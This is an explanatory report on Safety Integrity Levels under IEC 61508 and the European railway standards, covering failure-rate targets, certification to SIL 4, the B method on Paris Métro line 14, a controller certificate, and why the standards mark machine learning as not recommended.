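# Safety Integrity Levels and whether machine-learning components can be certified to SIL 4

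## What a Safety Integrity Level measures and how one is assigned

A Safety Integrity Level (SIL) specifies how rarely a safety function, meaning an action that protects people, such as braking a train before a closed signal, may fail. There are four levels, and SIL 4 is the strictest. The scale comes from IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. This standard covers electrical, electronic and programmable equipment that performs safety functions in any industry. Some industries have their own standards based on it, and European railways use EN 50126 and its companion standards. The IEC published the second edition of IEC 61508 in 2010 and put a draft of the third to a vote in 2025.

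*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) traces the standard to a dispute about software. Until the 1980s, protective equipment in industrial plants ran on electromechanical relays, which engineers found fairly easy to understand and check. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted that they should be trusted with safety. Software was harder to understand, its faults could stay hidden until a rare operating condition triggered them, and every change could introduce new ones. People raise much the same doubts about neural networks today.

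### A train and an occupied track

When a train approaches track occupied by a stationary train, the hazard, meaning the condition that could lead to an accident, is that the moving train runs past the last point at which it is still safe. The safety function is to brake it to a stop before that point. Once stopped, the train is in its safe state, in which this hazard can no longer lead to a collision. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on active functions like this one working when needed. A carriage body that absorbs crash energy also protects passengers, but it does so passively and therefore falls outside functional safety.

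On European main lines, the European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises speed and distance and commands the brakes. UNISIG, the manufacturers' consortium behind the ETCS specifications, published the safety targets in *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023). The document describes the central hazard as "exceedance of the safe speed or distance as advised to ETCS". Onboard and trackside equipment may each cause this hazard at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour.

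The words "as advised to ETCS" limit what these figures cover. They exclude cases where a track detector fails to register the standing train or the brakes do not respond to a correct command. They also exclude a fallen tree, because the signalling has no information about it. On a conventional line the driver looks out for trees and people, and this is the task for which driverless trains would need machine learning.

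Engineers try to design equipment so that it fails towards the safe state. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a controller that loses power also cuts the current to the shutdown valves, which puts the plant in its safe state. A train that stops for no reason on clear track has had a safe failure, and SIL targets count only dangerous failures. Stopping is not always safe, however. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a tunnel is a dangerous place for a burning train to stop. A separate European standard, EN 50553, therefore sets out how rolling stock must be able to keep running with a fire on board.

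### The two tables of targets

IEC 61508 has one table for functions that are rarely needed and another for functions that are needed often or continuously. A function is in low-demand mode if it is needed less than once a year on average. The emergency shutdown of a chemical plant is a typical example. The measure for low-demand functions is the PFD, the average probability that the function fails dangerously when it is needed.

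| SIL | PFD, low-demand mode | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | more than 10,000 and up to 100,000 demands |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | more than 1,000 and up to 10,000 demands |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | more than 100 and up to 1,000 demands |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | more than 10 and up to 100 demands |

A safety function operates in high-demand mode if it is called on more than once a year, and in continuous mode if it runs as part of normal operation, as train speed supervision does. For both modes, the measure is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

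| SIL | PFH, high-demand or continuous mode | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ per hour | more than 11,400 and up to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ per hour | more than 1,140 and up to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ per hour | more than 114 and up to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ per hour | more than 11 and up to 114 years |

The two tables are consistent for a function that faces one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10⁴, so if the function fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, hazardous events occur at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. The boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4 is 10⁻⁴ in one table and 10⁻⁸ per hour in the other.

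The figure of a hundred thousand years applies to one function on one train. A railway that runs 1,000 trains for 5,000 hours a year each accumulates five million operating hours a year. It would expect one dangerous failure every 20 years at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one every 200 years at 10⁻⁹.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of the standard's general part, presents the lower limits of the SIL 4 targets, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, as the best that a single, relatively complex system can currently achieve, though simple designs may do better. According to Lundteigen, designers who arrive at a required PFD below 10⁻⁵ treat it as unrealistic and rethink the design, and some industries rule out SIL 4 altogether. Railway signalling relies on SIL 4 because few other systems are available to help reduce the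 risk. For ETCS, UNISIG sets targets slightly below the table's lower limit by dividing each allowance of 10⁻⁹ into 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ for the equipment's own functions and 0.33 × 10⁻⁹ for its part in passing messages between track and train. There is no SIL 5, so the development process for SIL 4 applies.

### From accident frequency to SIL

Assigning a SIL means comparing how often the hazardous event would happen without the safety function against how often people are prepared to tolerate it. In Lundteigen's example, the pressure in a tank would rise above the design limit once in 5 years without protection, while the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years.

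Risk reduction needed = (1/5 per year) ÷ (1/10,000 per year) = 2,000

Highest permissible PFD = 1 ÷ 2,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

A PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴ falls in the SIL 3 band, so a single function that must provide all the required risk reduction needs SIL 3.

The electronic function need not provide all of the risk reduction. Lundteigen also divides it between an electronic function with a PFD of 10⁻² and a second safeguard of another type that fails at most once in 20 cases. Their combined PFD is 10⁻² × (5 × 10⁻²), which is again 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the risk from the tank is unchanged. The electronic function now needs only SIL 2 (a value of exactly 10⁻² lies on the border with SIL 1, and she takes the stricter level). Multiplying the two values is valid only if the safeguards fail independently.

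The tolerable frequency affects the SIL just as much. Offshore oil and gas operators often accept the loss of an installation's main safety provisions, such as its escape routes or control room, no more than once in 10,000 years. They typically set a limit ten times stricter, 10⁻⁵ per year, for any single type of event that could cause such a loss. Under that limit, the tank would need a risk reduction of 20,000 and a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is SIL 4. No formula can determine what the limit should be, and any such limit implies that some deaths are acceptable, as Lundteigen says.

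Railways in the European Union can instead start from the severity of the accident. Under EU rules, a technical failure that could directly cause an accident with many deaths may occur at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour. If it could kill one person or very few, the limit is 10⁻⁷. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste, Viacava and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the functions that would run a train without a driver, and adds limits of 10⁻⁶ for injuries without deaths and 10⁻⁵ for possible minor injuries.

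They then looked for barriers that work independently of the function. A barrier can be another technical system, a member of staff or a physical circumstance. For instance, if the holding brake fails to engage at a platform, the train rolls away only where the track slopes. Each barrier raises the permitted rate, and the final rate determines the SIL. The bands are the same as in the PFH table, with a category called Basic Integrity for rates of 10⁻⁵ and above. If a failure could lead to a collision but an independent barrier catches it 99 times in 100, the permitted rate rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the function drops from SIL 4 to SIL 2.

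This can greatly lower the integrity level a component needs, but only where the barriers exist. The designers of the driverless system wanted every function of its automatic driving module at Basic Integrity, so that the module would stay compatible with today's semi-automatic trains. This works for overspeed because ETCS protects against it completely and independently, provided its input data are correct. For some other functions, Foreste and colleagues did not find enough documented barriers and asked for design changes.

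Neither method depends on the technology inside the function. Relays, ordinary code and a trained network would all have to meet the same target, which applies to the whole chain from sensor to brake. Foreste and colleagues remark that detecting something on the line and reacting to it are hard to separate in a safety analysis. The IEC draft states explicitly that developers can apply the standard to part of a safety function, but that the standard provides no final SIL for that part. A trained network that recognises people on the track therefore has no SIL of its own, however good it is. A component can at most have a systematic capability, which is a rating of how rigorously it was developed.

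### Random and systematic failures

How engineers can know whether equipment meets a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour depends on what makes it fail. IEC 61508 recognises two kinds of failure. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, quotes the definitions from the standard's 2010 edition. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation, such as a corroded contact or an ageing capacitor. Nobody can tell when a particular part will break, but equipment with many parts fails at a fairly predictable rate. Engineers can therefore calculate a failure rate for the whole from the rates of its components.

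Every other failure of a safety system counts as systematic. A systematic failure has a definite cause, which can be removed only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation. The failure recurs if the same cause is recreated, and replacing the failed unit with a new one of the same design usually does not prevent this. Typical causes are human errors in the safety requirements, the design or installation of the hardware, and the design of the software.

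Software has no parts that wear out. Every copy of a program is identical, and with the same inputs and internal state it computes the same result, right or wrong. The computer running it does age, but its breakdowns count as hardware failures. A program's own faults were either there from the start or introduced by a later change, so Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* lists them as systematic. Running the same program on two computers therefore protects against a broken chip but not against an error in the program, because both computers make the same mistake at the same moment.

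Schäbe (2025) points out in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* that systematic failures also occur at random times, because the conditions that trigger them arise at random. An error that affects one rare combination of speed and gradient causes no failure until a train meets that combination. In this sense a program has a failure rate, and attempts to measure that rate by testing rely on this idea. But the rate depends on how the program is used as well as on the program itself, so it can change if that use changes.

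Schäbe, whose paper is mainly about hardware, gives an extreme example of a systematic failure. A device that cannot withstand the high voltage of a railway's power supply may perform well in every laboratory experiment, then fail the instant it is exposed to that voltage. Nobody could predict this failure from the laboratory statistics. By his account, nobody has known how to include systematic failures in the probability models, so groups of experts drew on experience to compile lists of measures intended to make these failures rare enough to neglect.

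According to the IEC draft, the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but developers may claim that a function achieves its numerical target if they have met all the requirements of the standard. Nobody therefore needs to have measured a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the software in a SIL 4 function. The calculation deals mainly with components breaking, and the level sets how much care developers must take with everything else. The inference that careful development makes failures rare is based on industrial experience and judgement.

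### Levels for cars and aircraft

ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels from ASIL A up to ASIL D. Hazards that need only ordinary quality management are classed as QM, below ASIL A. The level depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where they could occur, and whether a typical driver could still prevent them. Loss of braking on all wheels is an ASIL D hazard, and failed tail lights are ASIL A. Aviation's Design Assurance Levels run from DAL E, for failures with no effect on safety, up to DAL A, for catastrophic failures.

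All three scales require stricter development as the danger grows, and published comparisons often place ASIL D near SIL 3. No exact conversion is possible, and ISO 26262 doesn't give one. Every ASIL accounts for the driver's chance of averting the accident, whereas a SIL calculation includes human intervention only if the analyst enters it as a barrier. ASILs also have no numerical bands like those for SILs. The top levels cover accidents of different sizes, since the worst case is roughly a loaded passenger van for ASIL D and a full airliner for DAL A.

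### Machine learning in outline

People write the rules of a conventional program, whereas in machine learning they choose the general form of a calculation and a procedure adjusts the numbers in it, called parameters, until the results fit a collection of examples. A neural network that analyses images often has millions of parameters. For example, a network might report whether a camera image shows a person on the track. It multiplies the brightness values of the pixels by parameters, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function and repeats this over many layers. The final output is a single number, say between 0 for a clear track and 1 for a person.

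Training is the search for suitable parameters. Write xᵢ for the i-th example image, yᵢ for the correct answer that someone has attached to it, θ for all the parameters together and f(xᵢ; θ) for the network's output. With a function ℓ that measures how far the output is from the correct answer, training tries to make the average error over n examples small:

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

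The computer works out which way to move each parameter to reduce this error, shifts all of them slightly and repeats the process, often many thousands of times. Nobody ever writes down what a person looks like. Lundteigen describes the training data as an implicit specification.

Success on the training images is weak evidence that the network will work in use, since the camera will almost never produce exactly those images again. The network has to generalise, which means giving correct results for new inputs. Developers estimate how well it does this with test images kept out of the training, but the estimate holds only for images of the same kind, in the same proportions. If all the images come from summer days, an excellent test score is a poor guide to performance in snow at dusk. Developers therefore define an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system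 has to work, and try to collect data that cover it.

Developers usually freeze the network after training, so its parameters stay fixed and the same image produces the same output. Other systems keep learning in service, so they can change after an assessor has examined them. In this report, "machine-learning component" means a frozen one unless stated otherwise.

A frozen network, considered apart from the computer that runs it, can fail only systematically, because it does not wear out. If it misses a man in a dark coat in front of a dark embankment, it will miss him whenever it receives that same image, on every train that uses the same network, until someone changes the design, usually by retraining it. An ordinary program behaves the same way, but an engineer can often find the faulty line and correct it. The network's mistake results from millions of parameters acting together, none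 of which need be wrong on its own.

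## How a system is certified to SIL 4

Two kinds of equipment keep trains apart. An interlocking controls points and signals and blocks any combination that could send two trains towards each other. Train protection, such as ETCS, brakes a train that is about to go further than it is permitted to. *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska) puts both at SIL 4. It adds that a design passes type certification in Europe only if its makers have followed the railway standards of CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization.

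EN 50126 covers the railway system as a whole and how hazards and risks turn into requirements for its parts. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling equipment and the argument a supplier must make for its safety. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, is the software standard for both trains and trackside equipment.

### From requirements to the safety case

Work starts with a safety requirements specification. For train protection, this document specifies the function (brake before the train passes its limit), the SIL, the safe state, the allowed reaction time and what the equipment must do when it detects an internal fault. Lundteigen reproduces the process industry's checklist for such a document, which has more than two dozen items, including dangerous combinations of outputs and the extremes of temperature and electromagnetic interference the equipment will face. Engineers check all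 later work against this specification, so a hazard missing from it can go undetected in every later check.

Designers then choose an architecture, deciding how many channels the system needs and how the equipment will detect its own faults. A channel is a part that can perform the safety function on its own. Software developers usually picture the rest of the work as a V. They move down the left side from requirements through architecture and module design to code, then up the right side, testing single modules, then modules joined together, then the complete system.

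At every step, a verifier checks that the step's output agrees with its input, for instance that the module designs cover everything in the architecture. A validator checks whether the finished software meets its requirements and suits its intended use. A braking program can pass every verification step and still rest on a wrong assumption about how well trains brake on wet rails, which the validator is supposed to notice. CENELEC's *NEK EN 50716:2023* (2023) lists 47 documents for the whole process, from the quality assurance plan to the final assessment report, and highly recommends all of them from SIL 1 upwards.

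The supplier brings the evidence together in a safety case, which IEC describes as "clear, comprehensive and defensible arguments, supported by evidence". CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026) requires a signalling supplier's safety case to cover quality management, safety management and the technical reasons for believing the equipment is safe. An independent assessor then judges the safety case.

### Failure rate, architecture and systematic capability

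IEC 61508 sets three requirements for SIL 4, and a function's SIL is the lowest level that any of them allows. The rate of dangerous random hardware failures must meet the SIL 4 target. The hardware must also satisfy architectural constraints, which set how many faults each part of the system must tolerate. Every element, including software, must have a systematic capability of SC 4, meaning that its developers worked with the rigour the standard requires for SIL 4.

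The architectural constraints exist because engineers do not fully trust calculated failure rates. A supplier who assumes optimistic ones can make a weak design look excellent on paper. Lundteigen calls the constraints "brake pads" for such calculations.

The constraints depend on two quantities. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of dangerous faults that a part of the chain can suffer and still do its job. It is 0 for a single computer and 1 for a pair in which either computer can apply the brakes alone. The safe failure fraction (SFF) is the share of failures that either lead to the safe state or come to light in time:

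SFF = (λS + λDD) ÷ (λS + λDD + λDU)

Here λS is the rate of safe failures, λDD the rate of dangerous failures that the equipment detects, and λDU the rate of dangerous failures that it does not detect. Complex devices such as programmable controllers, whose failure modes nobody can list with certainty, face these limits:

| Safe failure fraction | Fault tolerance 0 | Fault tolerance 1 | Fault tolerance 2 |
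|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| Above 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Simple, well-understood devices such as valves and switches have a more lenient table, but even there a single device reaches SIL 3 at most.

Suppose a train protection computer has a total failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, of which 6 × 10⁻⁷ are safe failures, 3.95 × 10⁻⁷ are dangerous but detected, and 5 × 10⁻⁹ are dangerous and undetected. If the computer brakes the train as soon as it detects a fault, its dangerous failure frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is in the SIL 4 band. Its safe failure fraction is 99.5%, but the table limits a single computer with that fraction to SIL 3.

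Adding a second, identical computer raises the fault tolerance to 1 and the architectural limit to SIL 4. If both run the same SC 3 program, however, the function still reaches only SIL 3. (Whether two different SC 3 programs could together count as SC 4 is a separate question.)

A design can also miss SIL 4 because of its failure rate alone. For example, suppose two computers each fail 10⁻⁴ times per hour, again with a safe failure fraction of 99.5%. Each then has an undetected dangerous failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If 5% of those are common-cause failures, in which a single cause such as a power surge disables both computers, the pair fails dangerously at least 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. That rate is in the SIL 3 range, although the architecture would permit SIL 4.

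| Design, if the rest of the chain is good enough | Failure rate | Architecture | Program | Function can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good computer | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SC 4 | SIL 3 |
| Two good computers | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SC 3 | SIL 3 |
| Two cheap computers | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SC 4 | SIL 3 |
| Two good computers | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SC 4 | SIL 4 |

A system can pass the architectural test for SIL 4 even if none of its devices would achieve more than SIL 2 by itself. In one of Lundteigen's examples, three parallel channels contain four such devices, all of them complex. The architecture's level is that of the best channel, SIL 2, plus the fault tolerance of the arrangement, which is 2 because any one channel is enough, so it qualifies for SIL 4. The test does not cover the failure rate or how carefully the devices were developed.

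Suppliers with a long record of service can skip the safe failure fraction if every part of a SIL 4 chain tolerates two faults. The standard does not specify how much experience is enough. Exida, a certification company, suggests 30 million operating hours in at least ten different applications, which a thousand devices would take 3.4 years to collect. A hardware or software upgrade can invalidate the record.

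Signalling engineers approach the architecture somewhat differently. Under CENELEC's EN 50129, they must analyse the effects of each single fault, whether items meant to be independent really are, and how the equipment detects a fault and then stays in the safe state.

### The technique tables

To keep systematic failures rare, CENELEC's software standard lists techniques in tables and gives each of them a mark for every level:

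- M: mandatory.
- HR: highly recommended. A developer who leaves it out must explain what replaces it.
- R: recommended. It can form part of a package with other techniques.
- A dash: no recommendation for or against.
- NR: not recommended. A developer who uses it anyway must record the reasons.

Some of the entries show how the demands grow:

| Technique | SIL 1 and SIL 2 | SIL 3 and SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
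| Testing components by running them | HR | M |
| Traceability | HR | M |
| Formal proof of components | R | HR |
| Branch coverage in tests | R | HR |
| Static analysis (examining code without running it) | HR | HR |
| Error-correcting codes | – | – |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | NR | NR |

The tables do not distinguish between SIL 3 and SIL 4, so a railway programmer uses the same techniques for both, even though the target for dangerous failures is ten times stricter at SIL 4. IEC 61508 does separate the two levels in places. In a hardware table that Lundteigen reproduces, project management and documentation are mandatory at every level, but their required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 and SIL 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4.

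Developers do not have to use every technique. For component testing at SIL 3 and SIL 4, CENELEC approves two combinations. Both include running the code and measuring how much of it the tests exercised. One adds formal proof, and the other adds static analysis. An assessor must accept an approved combination and check only that the team applied it correctly. The developer must justify any other selection, and the assessor may reject it. A developer can therefore still use a technique marked NR, but must justify doing so. Artificial intelligence and machine learning are marked NR from SIL 1 to SIL 4.

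### What SIL 4 software needs

Traceability means that someone can follow each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it, then to the code, and then to the tests. If an assessor asks why a line of code is in the braking program, the supplier should be able to point to the requirement it implements.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. For example, a program might issue a brake command if the train is going too fast or has passed its position limit. One test with a speeding train runs every statement, including the brake command, so statement coverage is complete. Branch coverage also requires a test in which neither condition holds and the program skips the command. Compound condition coverage requires tests of the separate conditions, so that a working speed check does not mask a mistake in the position check. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, CENELEC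 calls for either branch coverage combined with compound condition or data flow coverage, or coverage of whole paths through the code, for each component. If some code is impractical to test, the developer must show by other means that it is correct.

The standard also regulates who does the work. Verifiers and validators may not specify requirements, design the software or write code, and nobody may test a component they programmed. At SIL 3 and SIL 4 the validator does not report to the project manager, and no software goes into operation without the validator's authorisation. CENELEC separates these roles because different people are less likely to share a misconception, and because those who judge safety should not feel pressure from colleagues, superiors or the budget.

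Even so, the introduction to the standard states that nobody knows how to prove that reasonably complex safety software is free of faults, especially faults in the specification and design.

### Software proved with the B method

Formal methods come closest to such a proof. Engineers write the specification in mathematical notation and prove that the program satisfies it. RATP, the Paris transport operator, turned to them in the 1980s because it doubted the safety of SACEM, a train protection system for the suburban line RER A with more than 60,000 lines of code. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that a team modelled the existing code in Z, a mathematical notation, and found about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the developers corrected before passengers used the system in 1989. Bonvoisin calls the original development process rigorous, which suggests that careful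 work alone may not make dangerous faults rare enough to neglect.

For Métro line 14, which opened without drivers in 1998, the supplier Matra Transport built the safety software with proof from the start. It used the B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial had developed. A B model describes the state of the system, an invariant (a condition that must always hold) and the operations that change the state. Let x be the point up to which a train may run and t the start of the occupied track ahead. The invariant is x ≤ t. An operation that extends the train's permission by a distance n may run only if x + n ≤ t, and it then replaces x by x + n. For this operation, the engineers have to prove:

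if x ≤ t and x + n ≤ t, then x + n ≤ t after the change

This is trivially true. If a programmer forgets the condition on n, the statement becomes "if x ≤ t, then x + n ≤ t", which is false for a large enough n. The proof then fails and exposes the mistake, even if no test tried such a value. Such statements are called proof obligations, and software generates them from the model. The engineers then refine the model in steps until it is detailed enough to translate into a programming language, proving at each step that the new version does only what the previous one allowed.

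The models for line 14 had more than 110,000 lines and yielded 86,000 lines of Ada code. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, reports 27,800 proof obligations. A computer proved most of them automatically, and people spent 7.1 person-months guiding the other 8.1%, about 2,250 proofs. Later B projects reached 158,000 lines.

Tests after the proofs found no bugs, and in 2009 the line was still running version 1.0 of the software. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that RATP's Claude Hennebert called the software "almost perfect the first time", and adds that it remains safe and reliable after more than 25 years. CLEARSY sells the tool for the B method, so it has an interest in this success, but a first version left unchanged for a decade is still good evidence of reliability. This record does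 not demonstrate a SIL 4 failure rate, though. Even a hundred trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would have accumulated only 12.5 million hours in 25 years, and a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in a billion hours.

The proof shows only that the code agrees with the formal specification, which people wrote and could have got wrong. It covers the safety-critical properties, not everything the software does. Because the proof cannot prevent processor errors, Line 14 used a coded processor, which attaches check codes to its data so that most hardware errors produce an invalid code. Engineers also sometimes give the provers extra mathematical rules, and a wrong rule could let a false proof through.

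When RATP converted line 1 to driverless operation with SIL 4 software written in B, it commissioned CLEARSY to review the work. CLEARSY reread the models and the Ada code, checked the added rules, validated the tests and reran the proofs.

### Who assesses and who authorises

Every railway software project from SIL 1 upwards needs an assessor. CENELEC lets the supplier or the customer appoint one, and the assessor may even work for the supplier, if organisationally independent of everyone on the project. Assessors have access to all project documents. They judge the choice of techniques, the competence of the staff and the evidence from verification and validation, and they can attend tests or demand more. Their report lists each departure from the standard and how much it matters.

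A certification body can issue a certificate based on such an assessment. The IEC does not certify anything itself and accepts no responsibility for the companies that certify against its standards. The safety authority gives permission to run trains. For main-line railways in the EU, this is either the European Union Agency for Railways or a national body. The intended readers of EN 50129 include these authorities, but CENELEC leaves the approval process to them. A supplier can therefore hold a SIL 4 certificate for a product that no railway yet has permission to use.

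### A certificate line by line

The PSS 4000-R is a programmable controller for railways from the German company Pilz. TÜV SÜD's *Certificate No. Z10 020132 0289 Rev. 02* (2026) covers it on a single page:

| Entry on the certificate | What it means |
|---|---|
| Holder: Pilz GmbH & Co. KG | The manufacturer, which may not transfer the certificate to others |
| Model: PSS 4000-R | The exact modules and software versions are in a separate list |
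| 24 V DC, −40 °C to +70 °C, IP 20 | Limits of use. IP 20 housings keep out fingers but not water |
| EN 50126-1, EN 50129 and EN 50716, each "up to SIL 4" | Suitable as part of safety functions up to this level |
| EN 50159, EN 50155, EN 45545-2 | Safety-related communication, electronics on trains and fire protection |
| Tested on a voluntary basis | Pilz chose to have the tests done |
| Test report PO84268C | The report and the user manuals are a mandatory part of the certificate |
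| 18 May 2026, valid until 17 May 2031 | Five years, unless TÜV SÜD cancels it earlier |

The words "up to" matter because a SIL belongs to a safety function, and the controller has no safety function until a customer programs one. The report behind the certificate calls the controller a "generic logic device" that reads inputs, calculates whatever logic the user has programmed and sets outputs, and states that the "safety function of the PSS 4000-R is defined by the application". One customer might use it to supervise a level crossing and another to operate doors. If a customer programs the wrong braking curve, a train can run into the one ahead even though the controller works perfectly.

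The customer must therefore do much of the remaining work. As a condition of use, the report requires the customer to follow the safety-related application conditions, a set of rules in Pilz's manuals, and to use only safety-certified modules for critical functions. Customers must write their programs with Pilz's own software tool, which TÜV SÜD classes as able to affect safety directly. At the first acceptance of each new application, the customer must also prove that the tests were complete. The assessment does not cover qualification tests, in which a railway tries the equipment under operating conditions before relying on it.

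EN 50129 reflects this division of labour by distinguishing generic safety cases from specific ones. Pilz supplied the contents of a generic case for its product. A signalling company can build on it with a case for a type of level crossing, for example, and then needs a specific case for each crossing it installs.

The version list also limits release 1.5.x of the controller's basic software to SIL 2. SIL 3 and SIL 4 require release 1.6.0 or later. The product name is the same in both cases, so a buyer who reads only the first page could miss this.

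Certificates also refer to particular editions of the standards. This one cites the 2018 edition of EN 50129, although CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026) replaced that edition in the month the certificate was issued. According to the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for the 2018 edition (EVS, 2018), conformity with that edition still creates a presumption of conformity with EU railway law until the Official Journal lists a successor.

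### Changes after certification

Before changing any software, a supplier must decide whether the change is major or minor and submit the reasons to the validator and, from SIL 1 upwards, to the assessor. CENELEC applies its maintenance rules even to minor changes. The supplier analyses how the change could affect the whole system, including the hardware and the people who use it, then repeats the necessary tests and validation. Those who revalidate must be as independent as the original validators. CENELEC also requires suppliers to archive compilers, test files and other tools so that they can rebuild an old version exactly.

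The software standard counts data as part of the software, so new parameters from retraining a neural network would be a change of this kind, even if the code stayed the same.

Small hardware changes are assessed too. In July 2025 TÜV SÜD revised its report on the Pilz controller because the company had added another supplier for terminals and pin headers, the parts that connect the wires. This thoroughness can delay security fixes. When someone discovers a security hole, the operator wants an update at once, but safety software must be developed, tested, validated and approved before it goes back on the train. CENELEC acknowledges this conflict and asks for a balance between speed and thoroughness.

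## What IEC 61508 and the railway standards say about AI

CENELEC marks AI as NR (not recommended) at every SIL. IEC 61508, the parent standard, is less clear, because its 2010 edition has only one row about AI in a table of techniques, and engineers disagree about what that row covers. The disagreement matters most in industries that have no safety standard of their own and apply IEC 61508 directly.

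### The entry from 2010

Table A.2 in Part 3 of IEC 61508 lists techniques for designing the architecture of safety software. Row 5 is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The standard makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" (NR) at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4.

Some engineers apply this to AI in general. *Digital Train Control* (Erskine and Milburn, 2019), a conference paper on driverless trains, reports that AI is "positively not recommended" above SIL 1 and concludes that the standards need to catch up with the technology. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the same account. It adds that a main objection to AI is complexity, because safety engineers want designs so simple that they obviously have no deficiencies.

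Jens Braband of Siemens Mobility, which makes signalling equipment, and Hendrik Schäbe of the certification company TÜV Rheinland read the row more narrowly. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they take it to mean AI that repairs or rearranges a control system after a fault, which would make the system unpredictable. A network that detects people on the track is one of the control system's normal features, not a reaction to a fault in it.

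The wording mostly supports them. The title includes "fault correction", and many of the neighbouring rows also concern how a system responds to failures, including error-detecting codes, returning to an earlier state, retrying a failed operation and continuing with reduced functions. Part 7 of the standard, which describes the techniques, presents AI as an aid to fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and "supervisory actions", on the grounds that the "rules might be derived directly from the specifications". That reason fits a program that applies rules written by experts, but a trained network has no such rules, and developers tend to use one where nobody can write a complete specification.

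Specialists have since also written as if IEC 61508 had no general rule on AI. In KAN's 2022 article *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, two experts at the German accident insurers' research institute find "no usable information" on AI in the standard. In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems that is also available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It states that mature functional safety standards do not yet deal with AI, although some forbid it.

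The broad reading still has some support, because "supervisory actions" could include a program that monitors a process and intervenes, as well as repairs. Analog Devices sees hope for AI in this phrase, but Part 7 only describes techniques, and a favourable description there does not cancel an NR mark in Part 3. If the purpose of the mark is to keep unpredictable behaviour out of control systems, a trained network raises the same concern, so applying the mark to one would fit its purpose better than its wording.

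The next row of the table, dynamic reconfiguration, is also not recommended (NR) at SIL 2 and above. One example in TR 5469 is a robot that changes its network's parameters as it learns. The narrow reading therefore helps only networks whose parameters stay fixed.

The dispute has limited consequences for a SIL 4 function. On the broad reading, a developer can still use a network if they justify the choice, because NR is not a ban. On the narrow reading, NR does not apply to the network, but the standard's other software requirements, such as traceability and testing, still do.

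Braband and Schäbe's method is also demanding. They want assessors to examine the network's mathematical model in depth and count its errors against the failures the function is allowed. In their example, a SIL 1 function may fail in at most one demand in ten, and they split this allowance equally between the hardware and the algorithm, giving each a failure probability of 0.05. The same split at SIL 4 would leave the algorithm 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one dangerous error in 20,000 demands. The method treats the network's errors like random hardware failures, whereas IEC 61508 counts all software failures as systematic, so they are proposing a kind of assessment that the existing standard does not provide for.

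### The entry for railways

The railway entry is broader and stricter:

| Entry | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3:2010, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" | No such level | – | NR | NR | NR |
| EN 50716:2023, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" | – | NR | NR | NR | NR |

The title of CENELEC's entry names machine learning and does not mention fault correction, so a railway developer cannot read the entry narrowly as covering only fault correction. The entry is marked NR at every level except Basic Integrity, the category below SIL 1. If the automatic driving module that Foreste and colleagues studied stayed at Basic Integrity, it could contain a trained network without conflicting with this entry.

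In April 2026 CENELEC sent its members a draft amendment to the standard, much of which appears in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*. The amendment is meant to clear up misunderstandings about AI without changing any technical requirement. The working group says it did not relax the rules because standards for verifying and validating AI in safety-critical fields are still at an early stage. The amendment leaves the marks in the table as they are and changes only the table's reference to the explanatory text.

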